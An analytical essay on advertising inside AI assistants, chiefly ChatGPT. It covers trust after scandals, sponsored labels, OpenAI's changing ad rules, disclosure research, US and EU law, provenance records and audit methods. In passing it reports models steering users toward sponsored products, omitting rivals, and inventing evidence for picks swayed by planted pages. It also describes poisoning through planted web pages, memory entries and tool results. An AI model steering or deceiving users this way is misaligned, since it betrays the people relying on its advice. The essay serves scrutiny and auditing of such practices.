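The Facebook case is larger and better documented. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people had installed the app, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook restricted apps' access to data, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised and testified before Congress.

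Facebook users' stated trust in the company dropped sharply. In surveys by the Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy, the share who agreed that Facebook was committed to protecting their personal information fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018, after Zuckerberg's testimony. The question was about privacy, the subject of the scandal, and coverage was at its height, so the 2018 survey probably measured the reaction at its strongest.

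Facebook use barely changed. Pew found that 68% of American adults used Facebook in January 2018 and 69% in early 2019. Facebook reported 184 million daily users in the United States and Canada at the end of 2017 and 186 million a year later. In Europe, daily users fell from 282 million to 278 million and then recovered. Facebook blamed the dip on new European privacy rules, which were introduced around the same time.

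Some people changed how they used Facebook. In a Pew survey in the early summer of 2018, 54% of adult users said they had adjusted their privacy settings in the past year, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. That year began well before the scandal, so the figures don't measure how many people acted because of it. The analytics company Mixpanel later estimated that likes, posts and shares had fallen by almost 20% in the year or so after April 2018. Facebook had already been showing fewer viral videos, which it estimated had cut the time people spent on the site by 50 million hours a day, so lost trust may explain only part of the decline.

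Trust can fall 51 points in a poll while the number of users barely changes, so the Ipsos finding that 63% would trust AI search less gives little reason to predict that people will stop using AI assistants. It would also help to measure what users do as well as how many there are, because someone who opens an app once a day and posts nothing still counts as a daily user.

A similar scandal may hurt an assistant more, for two reasons. People who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, while the runner can ask another assistant about shoes without persuading anyone else to switch. And the misuse of data didn't make friends' holiday photographs any less genuine, whereas secret payments would bias the advice itself. But much of what people ask an assistant has nothing to do with sponsors, so they may keep using it for that.

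### Why people keep using an assistant after bad news

People may keep using the assistant because they still trust it, are used to it, find the alternatives worse, or never heard the news. Those who still trust it may accept the next steered recommendation without checking it, while those who stay for lack of a better option may check everything and resent having to.

Most users probably don't use AI mainly because they trust it. In the survey that Simon describes, 64% said they used AI because it gave them faster and easier answers, and 21% because it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they consider inaccurate. Yet the share of adults who at least sometimes get news this way rose from 9% to 15%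 in a year. The 57% would not include people who had stopped getting news from chatbots after too many mistakes.

The best evidence on habit again comes from Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were spending about 22% less time on the Facebook app than a comparison group. They had taken a break without learning anything new about the company, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with an AI assistant, although a long outage would be similar.

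The lack of alternatives matters most when the advice is important. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to medical care. They may want to believe that the only adviser they have is a good one, or they may have had less chance to hear a doctor contradict it. In either case, they would find it hard to stop using the assistant if it turned out to be steering them. Shoppers have many alternatives, though an assistant that already knows a runner's shoe size and old injuries is a little harder to replace.

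The simplest explanation is that many users didn't know about the incidents. It is also the easiest to test, but reports on the incidents rarely include how many users knew. If 30% of users hear about a scandal and 10% of those who hear leave, total use falls by 3%, which looks like indifference. If all users heard and reacted the same way, use would fall by 10%.

The four explanations predict different results if researchers collect the right data:

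| Why people stay | What a researcher could do | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Record how often users check advice before acting on it | Informed users check no more than before |
| Habit | Pay a random group to take a month off | Many use the assistant less afterwards |
| Lack of alternatives | Give a random group free access to a good rival, with their saved preferences copied over | Many switch once switching is easy |
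| Ignorance | Tell a random group about the incident | They change their behaviour and the others don't |

The results would probably be mixed. Sorting the data by type of question would help, because a suspicious user may first change what she asks about. If a runner lost trust in ChatGPT's recommendations and stopped asking it about shoes in February 2026, but still had it correct her emails, OpenAI would still count her among its 1.2 billion weekly users.

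## Whether labels and separate advertisements preserve trust

People kept using ChatGPT after it began to show advertisements, but those advertisements were labeled and appeared outside the answer. Users may have reacted so little because of this design, or because they ignored the advertisements. The difference matters because labels are the usual proposal for preventing hidden manipulation.

### What a label has to do

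A "Sponsored" label beside a shoe in the answer the runner receives helps her only if she sees it, understands that somebody with an interest in the sale paid for what she is reading, and gives the advice less weight. In a hypothetical case where half of all users saw the label, 60% of those understood it, and half of those who understood it gave the advice less weight, the label would work for 15% of users. The first figure is realistic, since about half the participants in Tang and colleagues' chatbot experiment missed the "Sponsored" link.

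The word "Sponsored" doesn't give a user enough information to adjust her trust correctly. Suppose eight shoes fit the runner's request, and an independent assistant would pick the best one for her 60% of the time. If the manufacturer bought only an advertisement under the answer, the recommendation is still 60% likely to be right. If it bought the recommendation itself, the assistant would name that shoe whatever she needed, and the chance falls to one in eight, or 12.5%. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely after reading the answer, she should put the chance at about 36%, which is too low if the recommendation is honest and far too high if it was bought.

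Labelling is harder when the promotion is part of the answer's wording. The obvious place for a label is the sentence that praises the sponsor's shoe. But in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the caveats and flat descriptions given to the other books best predicted a sponsored choice, and nobody would think of labelling those. If an assistant leaves out a rival shoe, there is no text to label. Readers can't easily make up for a missing label either, since advertisements can be hard to recognise when a model blends them subtly into its answer, according to a 2024 finding cited in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

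A user may also see the label and fail to connect it with the assistant's arguments, as many of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers seem to have done. Even a user who understands the label doesn't know what the assistant would otherwise have said. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) starts from an experiment in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. With a "Sponsored" label, the traveller would know to be careful but still wouldn't know about the cheaper flight. The paper's remedy is to ask the assistant for a table, which supplies that information. A request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one) defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but this works only for people who think of asking.

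A separate advertisement avoids most of these problems, because the runner can ignore it and still use the answer. It also has little room to persuade her, because ChatGPT's advertisers get only 50 characters for a title and 100 for a description, according to *CHO-Bench* (2026), a test of how models rank advertisements.

Xu and colleagues propose a compromise that puts advertisements inside the answer but keeps them out of the assistant's own wording. The assistant writes its answer first, and the system then inserts finished advertisements between the sentences without changing either. Each advertisement stays the same for weeks, so the company can check it beforehand and mark exactly where it begins and ends.

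### How ChatGPT picks and places an advertisement

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (February 9, 2026), says that the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and past responses to advertisements. Someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Each advertisement carries a "sponsored" label and is visually separate from the answer. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on their advertisements, but not what anyone wrote.

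The information ChatGPT uses to choose ads now seems to differ between users. At the end of August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the ad system used the current conversation and not past chats or memories. On the same day, OpenAI wrote that the system might also use a person's wider activity in ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings.

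EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the more detailed explanation of the system that OpenAI gave in October. The system first turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, which it uses to find possible advertisements. A language model trained for the purpose then reads the conversation and proposes candidates. After checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement, an auction sets the placement and the price, and a final check can block an unsuitable advertisement. At launch, OpenAI had said only that it would show the most relevant advertisement first.

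Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that advertisers can't see the search queries and that OpenAI isn't planning reports on individual prompts. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that a shoe manufacturer, for example, can't find out which questions its advertisements appeared under.

OpenAI says its advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the answers. If so, the conversation influences the advertisement, but the advertisement can't directly influence the answer. This account is better evidence that answers are independent of advertising than a bare promise, although both come from OpenAI. It doesn't rule out slower influence, such as training the answering model in a way that happens to produce more conversations about shopping.

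The visual separation is less clean because, although the advertiser supplies the advertisement, another OpenAI model writes a neutral introduction for each placement. Qiu and Mei report that Microsoft's Copilot has a similar feature, called an "ad voice", which explains how the advertisement relates to the conversation. In such an introduction, the runner might read that she is seeing a certain shoe because she mentioned her wide feet. This would help her understand the advertisement, but it would also sound like her adviser talking. Because a model writes the introduction on the spot, nobody can check it in advance as they could check a finished advertisement.

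### How the rules changed during 2026

In February OpenAI said advertisements could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. In April it stopped blocking medical, legal and financial advice by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In July it set out which health and finance products qualified and in which countries, and on August 10 it added rules on housing and job listings. The August rules kept advertisements out of conversations about personal health and required health and finance advertisers to get individual approval. They still barred advertisements for legal advice.

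By November 20, OpenAI's rules on what can be advertised had also changed. Its *Ad policies* (2026) allows licensed lawyers in the United States to advertise. Approved American advertisers can also promote health insurance, hospitals, medical tests, dietary supplements, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. Political advertisements and those for debt settlement and credit repair remain banned.

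The current rules depend less on the topic than on the person's situation. OpenAI shows no advertisements when somebody discloses a sensitive health condition, either their own or that of a relative or close friend. It also excludes advertisements from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. An advertisement may appear if the runner asks which insoles are the most durable, but none should if she says she is afraid that the lump on her foot is cancer. A question about insoles for heel pain falls between these cases. The policy says that a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out advertising, so OpenAI's system has to decide whether to show an advertisement.

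Outsiders can't easily tell how well the system draws this line. The marketing software company SE Ranking put 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT in the United States on July 23 and saw advertisements on 25.94% of them, and on 28.69% of those in its healthcare category. As Search Engine Journal points out, the healthcare figure doesn't show that the safeguards failed, because the prompts were shopping questions about health products, not accounts of anyone's illness. SE Ranking did not include the list of prompts in its report, and it sells a service for tracking such advertisements.

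I think the newer rule is defensible, because someone comparing health insurance may find an advertisement useful, and a ban on whole subjects would exclude many harmless questions. But bad advice about a loan costs far more than bad advice about shoes, so OpenAI has moved advertising towards the subjects where users have most to lose. The original restriction lasted about two months. OpenAI had said in February that it would expand as its safeguards improved, so it did not break a permanent promise. But the February announcement, which OpenAI last updated on August 11, still contains the old restriction, so it misinforms users who look up the rules there.

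The number of advertisers also grew quickly. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service system in May and let advertisers pay per click. Until then, they had paid by how many people saw an advertisement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform by October 21 and that it covered 89 countries. Automated systems now do most of the checking. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported deals with two companies whose software places advertisements across many websites.

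Payment per click gives OpenAI a reason to want advertisements that people find hard to ignore. Many are currently easy to ignore. SE Ranking found that 14.35% of the advertisements it saw were no more closely related to the question above them than to a randomly chosen question. The figure was 2.6% for questions about pets and 54.2% for news and politics. People are unlikely to mistake a badly matched advertisement for advice, but as matching improves, they will depend more on the label to tell the two apart.

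### Conversations with a sponsor's agent

In September OpenAI began testing a format that removes the 150-character limit. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduces Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. Users can explain what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the business's website, according to Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (2026). OpenAI labels the conversation and keeps it separate from the one in which the advertisement appeared. The first test involved selected advertisers in the United States.

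The label clearly applies to everything the agent writes, because all of it comes from the sponsor's side. In that respect, the format is more honest than a paid sentence inside an independent answer. The runner also has to choose to start the conversation.

Once the runner has started the sponsored agent, though, it can do nearly everything that made the chatbots in the book experiment persuasive, even to shoppers who had been warned and shown labels. OpenAI's rules allow it to remove advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance, functionality or voice closely enough to make users think they are part of the product. A sponsored agent shares much of that functionality by design because it answers questions inside ChatGPT, so the runner has to rely mainly on the label to remember whom she is talking to.

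In early October, OpenAI added visual advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). It has also said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In marketing, native advertising takes the form of the material around it.

### Whether the separation has held

There is no public evidence that an advertiser has changed one of ChatGPT's answers. The answers therefore appear to have stayed independent of advertising, though people outside OpenAI have little ability to tell. The separation between advertising and sensitive subjects has narrowed. Advertisements have also become more like answers in form, first with introductions written by a model and then with agents that hold conversations.

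OpenAI's statements about trust have become vaguer. In March it reported no impact on its trust metrics. In August it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". A measure can fall slightly and remain strong, so the August statement is consistent with a small loss of trust.

If the separation fails, it will harm some users more than others, because people on the more expensive plans see no advertisements. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study with 91 simulated accounts in which lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements.

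Good labels may also create a new problem, because the more reliably an assistant labels its advertisements, the more its users will trust everything without a label. If the runner sees a labelled shoe below the answer, she may conclude that nobody paid for the shoe above it. OpenAI encourages this conclusion, since the example in its launch announcement includes a note that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The note may be true and still mislead her, because a planted web page could have swayed the answer without OpenAI or its advertisers being involved.

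### Where readers want a labelled advertisement

The largest recent experiment on labels, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September. It used 258 conversations, each with a language model's answer and a matching advertisement. The advertisement appeared before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, and the rest of the answer stayed the same. The advertisements had a median length of 25 words, compared with 194 for the answers. In one condition the advertisement had no label, and in the other it appeared in brackets after the word "Sponsored".

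Participants compared two positions at a time. Four positions make six pairs, so 258 conversations gave 1,548 comparisons in each condition. For each pair, participants said which version read more naturally, made the advertisement easier to notice, kept the answer more useful, was more likely to make them click, seemed more trustworthy and less manipulative, and was better overall. They could call it a tie. The six questions produced 18,576 judgments across the two conditions.

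Ai and colleagues turned the judgments into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a position that people liked no more or less than the others would score 0.25.

| Position of the advertisement | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, with label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
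| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People preferred the advertisement late in the answer when it had no label, and after the answer when it had one. The change is too large to be due to chance, but the preferences are moderate. Leaving ties aside, readers would choose the late position over the one after the answer about 56% of the time without a label (0.352 / 0.633), and the position after the answer about 59% of the time with one (0.364 / 0.616). Each percentage is the preferred position's score divided by the sum of the two positions' scores.

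Perhaps an advertisement inside an answer seems smooth until it is labelled, and then seems like an interruption. This would explain why a company might prefer to weave in promotion without a label, since readers like this better than an unlabelled advertisement at the end.

The results for clicks are more encouraging. When Ai and colleagues asked people which advertisement they would click on if they had to choose one, the final position scored highest both without a label (0.325) and with one (0.369). Readers also like this position best when the advertisement has a label, so advertisers have reason to want the placement that readers prefer. ChatGPT already puts its advertisements there. However, the study measured forced choices on a questionnaire, not real clicks.

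We can't tell from the experiment whether labels preserve trust, because Ai and colleagues compared only two labelled versions or two unlabelled ones, never one of each. Even if the label had halved people's trust in all four positions, the scores would look the same. Participants also knew that each version contained an advertisement because they answered questions about it, whereas a real user may not notice one.

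Ai and colleagues also asked eight leading models to make the same judgments, and the models were poor substitutes for people. Even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its decisions when the two versions swapped places. Nearly all the models preferred the final position whether or not the advertisement had a label. In the labelled condition, Claude Opus 4.6 gave that position a score of 0.846, while people gave it 0.364. A company that tests its labels on a model could therefore misjudge how its users would react.

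Surveys add little evidence on whether labels preserve trust. In April 2025, Xu and colleagues asked 48 people about advertisements in chatbot answers. Two considered them acceptable and 31 considered them unacceptable. More than a third of the written comments mentioned trust and objectivity. One participant wrote of the advertisements that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence". Xu and colleagues conclude that users will accept advertisements only if they are clearly disclosed, responsible and relevant. The comments show what worried people, but not whether a label would have satisfied them.

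A better experiment would give people the same shopping question and one of four answers: one without promotion, one with a labelled advertisement below it, one with labelled promotion in its wording, and one with the same promotion unlabelled. The researchers would choose questions with a known best product and ask people to rate the answer and the advertisement separately. They could then see whether a label lowered trust in the paid part, the rest of the answer, or both, and whether people bought better products.

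### How disclosure can backfire

Even honest labels may do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better look at it. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Others earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 when this conflict of interest was hidden, and about $24 when they knew the guesser would learn about it. The guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, and their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18.

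Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

An assistant may have no conscience to ease, but the people who write its instructions do, and they may feel more comfortable asking for harder selling once they have added a label. The other explanation doesn't depend on conscience. If a company trained a sales agent to sell as much as possible and labels reduced its sales, training would reward any behavior that made up the loss. The book experiment doesn't test this, because the chatbots with and without labels had the same instructions to persuade.

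In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI in their work, for example to mark students' assignments, lost trust compared with people who disclosed nothing. People whose AI use someone else revealed lost even more.

These experiments concern people who admit to using AI, so they apply only by analogy to an assistant that discloses a sponsor. They still suggest a worrying incentive. Suppose a company would certainly lose 10 points of trust by disclosing a payment, and would lose 25 if a journalist exposed it. If the chance of exposure is one in five, the expected loss from secrecy is only 5 points. A company that cared only about trust would then keep the payment secret, even though exposure would do more damage than disclosure.

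Defenders of disclosure usually argue that it should sometimes lower trust. A recommendation that a manufacturer paid for is less likely to be the best one for the user, so a label that leaves her trust unchanged has failed. Onora O'Neill's argument that trust is good only when well placed leads to the same conclusion.

I find this reply convincing for payments, but not for every disclosure. If a teacher marks just as accurately with AI as without it, students are wrong to trust the marks less after hearing about the AI. A payment for a recommendation, by contrast, is directly relevant to how good the advice is, though people can still overreact by distrusting everything else the assistant tells them. A good label therefore lowers trust only in the paid material. A separate advertisement makes this easier because the runner can see where the paid material ends.

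The reply also doesn't help an honest company that loses trust while its secretive rivals keep theirs. Disclosure seems likely to last only if the law requires it of every company.

### The law on advertising inside answers

In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a policy on how it applies this rule to native advertising. Under the policy, which Xu and colleagues quote, promotional messages "not identifiable as advertising to consumers are deceptive if they mislead consumers" into thinking them independent or impartial. The policy predates AI assistants but doesn't depend on the medium. If a manufacturer secretly paid for the wording of the answer the runner received, she would think the advice was impartial, and the practice would very probably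 be deceptive.

It is less clear how much a label would have to cover. A company could label the sentence about the sponsor's shoe but not the three dull sentences about rival shoes, each of which might be true. A regulator could argue that the whole answer was misleading, but would have to show that the payment had also shaped those three sentences.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about chatbot answers. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes its claim that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at "truthful and accurate outputs" and have no reason to expect answers distorted by "undisclosed ideological objectives". Secretly steering a system towards such objectives could therefore break Section 5, even if a company did it to comply with a state law. The statement singles out Colorado's AI Act.

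The FTC's proposed policy statement addresses ideology rather than advertising. The instruction that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump seems to fit its description, although the statement's own examples concern efforts to prevent discrimination. Its reasoning would apply equally to hidden payments, because users don't expect those either. But the proposal covers how the FTC would interpret existing law and creates no new duty to label anything. The FTC took comments until July 31 and did not say whether or when it would adopt a final version.

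European law became relevant to ChatGPT's advertisements in late August, when they reached 31 European countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The European Union has no rule specifically for promotion inside a chatbot's answer, but several general rules come close to covering it.

| EU rule | What it requires | Does it cover promotion woven into an answer? |
|---|---|---|
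| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses must make commercial intent clear. It always bans unlabelled paid articles and unlabelled paid placement in search results. | Yes, if hiding the payment is likely to change what a consumer decides to buy. It is less certain that a chatbot's answer counts as an article or a search result. |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms must mark each advertisement and show who paid for it. | Doubtful. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and a private chat doesn't obviously fit. |
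| AI Act, transparency rules | Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. | No. An assistant can comply without mentioning a sponsor. |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Companies may not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. | Only in serious cases. An overpriced shoe wouldn't qualify, but a ruinous loan might. |

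The 2005 directive is the oldest of these laws and the most useful against hidden payments. The law written for AI covers them least, and a shopper who knows she is talking to a machine still doesn't know whose interests it serves.

A company that secretly took payment to change the wording of its recommendations would probably already be breaking the law in both the United States and Europe. A regulator would still have to prove that the payment changed the answer, and the answer itself rarely contains evidence of this.

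## Whether provenance and outside checks can show what shaped a recommendation

Evidence that a payment changed an answer might come from a provenance record. Failing that, somebody has to test the assistant.

A provenance record could cover which sources the assistant used, who produced them, and which instructions or payments influenced its choice. A record may include some of these and omit others, so the runner could know every source and author behind her shoe recommendation but not that the manufacturer had paid for it. Four kinds of record already exist, and each covers only part of what she would want to know.

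| Record | What the runner can learn from it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which pages supposedly support the answer | Pages the assistant read but didn't cite, shoes it left out, payments |
| Content credentials | Who signed a picture or other file, and how they made it | Whether the content is true, and why the assistant used it |
| Published instructions | What the company tells the assistant in every conversation | Unpublished instructions, training, the ranking of search results |
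| Visible memory | What the assistant has saved about her | Who planted an entry, and whether it affected this answer |

### Citations

Assistants that search the web usually link to pages meant to support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links opened and 94% of its pages were relevant, yet fewer than half supported its claims.

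Searching more made the models' sources less likely to support their claims. With a limit of two tool calls, such as searches or page visits, GPT-5.4's sources supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. A user would probably assume the longer search was more careful.

The test was strict. A language model judged the claims and failed any that the cited page didn't mention or that the model was unsure about. A link at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Other tests have given better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The paper also reports that 3% to 13% of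 the web addresses cited by models are made up. These estimates vary too much to give a single figure for how often cited pages support the claims, and newer models may do better.

Even a correct citation gives no information about the alternatives. A link may prove that the recommended shoe comes in a wide fitting, but not that three others are wider and cheaper. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. Leaving most pages out isn't suspicious, since many are irrelevant or repeat each other, but the citations would also look normal if a sponsor had paid to have its rivals left out.

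In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented references did so as much as valid ones. Highlighting how confident the AI was in each passage lowered trust, even when the confidence was high. A company that wants users to trust its assistant therefore has more reason to add references than to admit uncertainty.

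Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) got a slightly more encouraging result in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In their study, 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and got answers with no links, one link or five links. For some people, the links were taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant links, but more than answers with none. Perhaps they noticed the mismatch more easily because they had chosen the questions. One link raised trust as much as five, and participants checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

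In that experiment, the researchers added the relevant links after ChatGPT had written its answer, by searching Google for pages that matched it and attaching the top results, so the answer wasn't based on them. A company could do the same with a paid recommendation, by choosing the shoe because of the payment and then finding honest reviews that praise it. The citations would all be accurate even though they had no influence on the choice.

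### Content credentials, published instructions and memory

Content credentials are signed records of who made a file, how they made it and whether they used AI. A camera or editing program attaches the record, along with a digital fingerprint of the content. If anyone alters the file later, the fingerprint no longer matches. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, maintains the main standard for these records.

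The signature shows who vouches for the content but not whether it is true, and a manufacturer can sign a misleading picture of its own shoe. Many websites also strip the record when people upload files, so a missing credential proves little. The runner already knows that ChatGPT wrote her answer, so a signature confirming it wouldn't help her. Credentials might be more useful on the pages an assistant reads. If testing laboratories signed their reviews, an assistant could reject a page falsely attributed to one of them. Signed reviews wouldn't stop somebody from posting fake ones on a forum under an ordinary account.

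Published instructions come closest to showing what influenced a choice. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode in May 2025. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, outsiders could see that xAI had recently added a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that xAI then deleted the line. But xAI blamed instructions from outdated code elsewhere in the system, and publishing one set of instructions doesn't show that there are no others.

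Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest doesn't guarantee that it will. In one part of *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-4o was used as an assistant for a travel site with sponsors and recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 45% of trials. When the researchers told it to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended that flight in 26%. Sponsors can also reach a model outside the company's instructions. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines advertisements placed in the results that outside tools send back to a model. The user may never see those results.

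Visible memory is the easiest record to act on, because the runner can delete an entry that a website planted. But a planted entry may look like something she once asked for, and the list doesn't show whether the assistant used it to choose her shoe. ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations that don't appear as saved entries. A better list would show each entry's date and the link that created it, and the assistant would name in its answer the entries it used.

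Microsoft's researchers also suggest asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This is easy and might expose a crude instruction, but I wouldn't rely on it. In the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, the models' explanations left out the effect of list position. When Luo and Chen used planted pages to sway models' picks, the models gave made-up evidence for those picks.

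### Testing an assistant with matched questions

Outsiders can look for steering without the company's records. They ask an assistant the same questions many times, with and without a commercial interest present, and compare how often it favours each option. Researchers call such testing an audit.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a manufacturer's advertising changes which shoes ChatGPT recommends. She writes 40 questions that runners might ask. She puts each one to ChatGPT ten times while the manufacturer is advertising and ten times while it isn't, with these invented results:

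| Shoe favoured | Without advertising (400 answers) | With advertising (400 answers) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's shoe | 48 (12%) | 72 (18%) | +6 points |
| Rival A | 160 (40%) | 132 (33%) | −7 points |
| Rival B | 120 (30%) | 124 (31%) | +1 point |
| Other shoes | 72 (18%) | 72 (18%) | 0 |

The sponsor's shoe gained 6 percentage points, and Rival A lost about as much. The standard error of the gain, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

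√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 400) ≈ 0.025

The 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus about twice its standard error, or roughly 1 to 11 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although the effect could be very small. The result applies only to these 40 questions. Asking 400 different questions once each would tell the auditor more about runners' questions in general than asking one question 400 times.

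If the manufacturer advertised in July but not in June, a new version of ChatGPT could have produced the same gap. The auditor could avoid this problem by working with a small manufacturer that buys advertisements through OpenAI's self-service system and switches them on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) used a similar method for a different purpose in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*. Their volunteers submitted 477 advertisements to Google and Facebook and found systematic errors in how the companies enforced their rules on political advertising. This approach doesn't require permission to see inside OpenAI, but it can't reveal a secret deal with another manufacturer because the auditor can't switch that deal off.

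An auditor who tests many brands will also get false alarms. If she tested 100 brands at the usual 95% confidence level and none had any influence, about five would still appear to have some, so she should retest those before accusing anyone. Differences between accounts can mislead her too, so she could run pairs of identical accounts to see how much their results differ by chance.

Auditors can also measure an influence in money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested models on pairs of products with the same price, ratings and specifications, adding a marketing cue to one product and then raising its price in steps of up to 26%. If an assistant still preferred a shoe with a badge at 12% above its rival's price but not at 18%, the badge would be worth between 12% and 18% of the rival's price. A shopper would understand this more easily than a change in probability.

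Somebody also has to decide what each answer recommended, which is hard to do reliably. When three models classified the same 1,000 replies for *Just Ask for a Table*, they counted 47%, 65% and 71% as sponsored recommendations. An early version of the researchers' software gave 4.7% because the judging model reached its output limit before giving a verdict. An auditor should use the same judge for both conditions and have people check a sample.

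Matched questions can miss steering that happens over the course of a conversation. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, the simulated assistant did harm only when explicitly told not to ask about the rival product's important feature, and a milder incentive had no effect. For example, an auditor who mentioned her wide feet in her first message would never discover that the assistant avoids asking about width. She could test for this by having some of her simulated shoppers reveal their needs only when asked.

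Even a large dataset provides little evidence about steering without a comparison. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that in 96.37% of ad placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is mildly reassuring, but SE Ranking doesn't say how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had not advertised. An answer can also recommend a shoe without citing its maker.

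### Who sees ChatGPT's advertisements

Outsiders have learned more about who sees ChatGPT's advertisements than about whether advertising affects its answers. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published an analysis on the subject in October 2026. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans.

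The data appear to come from an audit that the three published in August with Ro Encarnación. According to Communicate, they created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers across 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations. Lower-income accounts were more likely to see advertisements, regardless of race. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income.

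That adds up over realistic differences in income. For an account with $50,000 more in income, the odds would be about 0.36 times as high (0.98⁵⁰). Because the 2% is rounded, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.47, even before allowing for chance.

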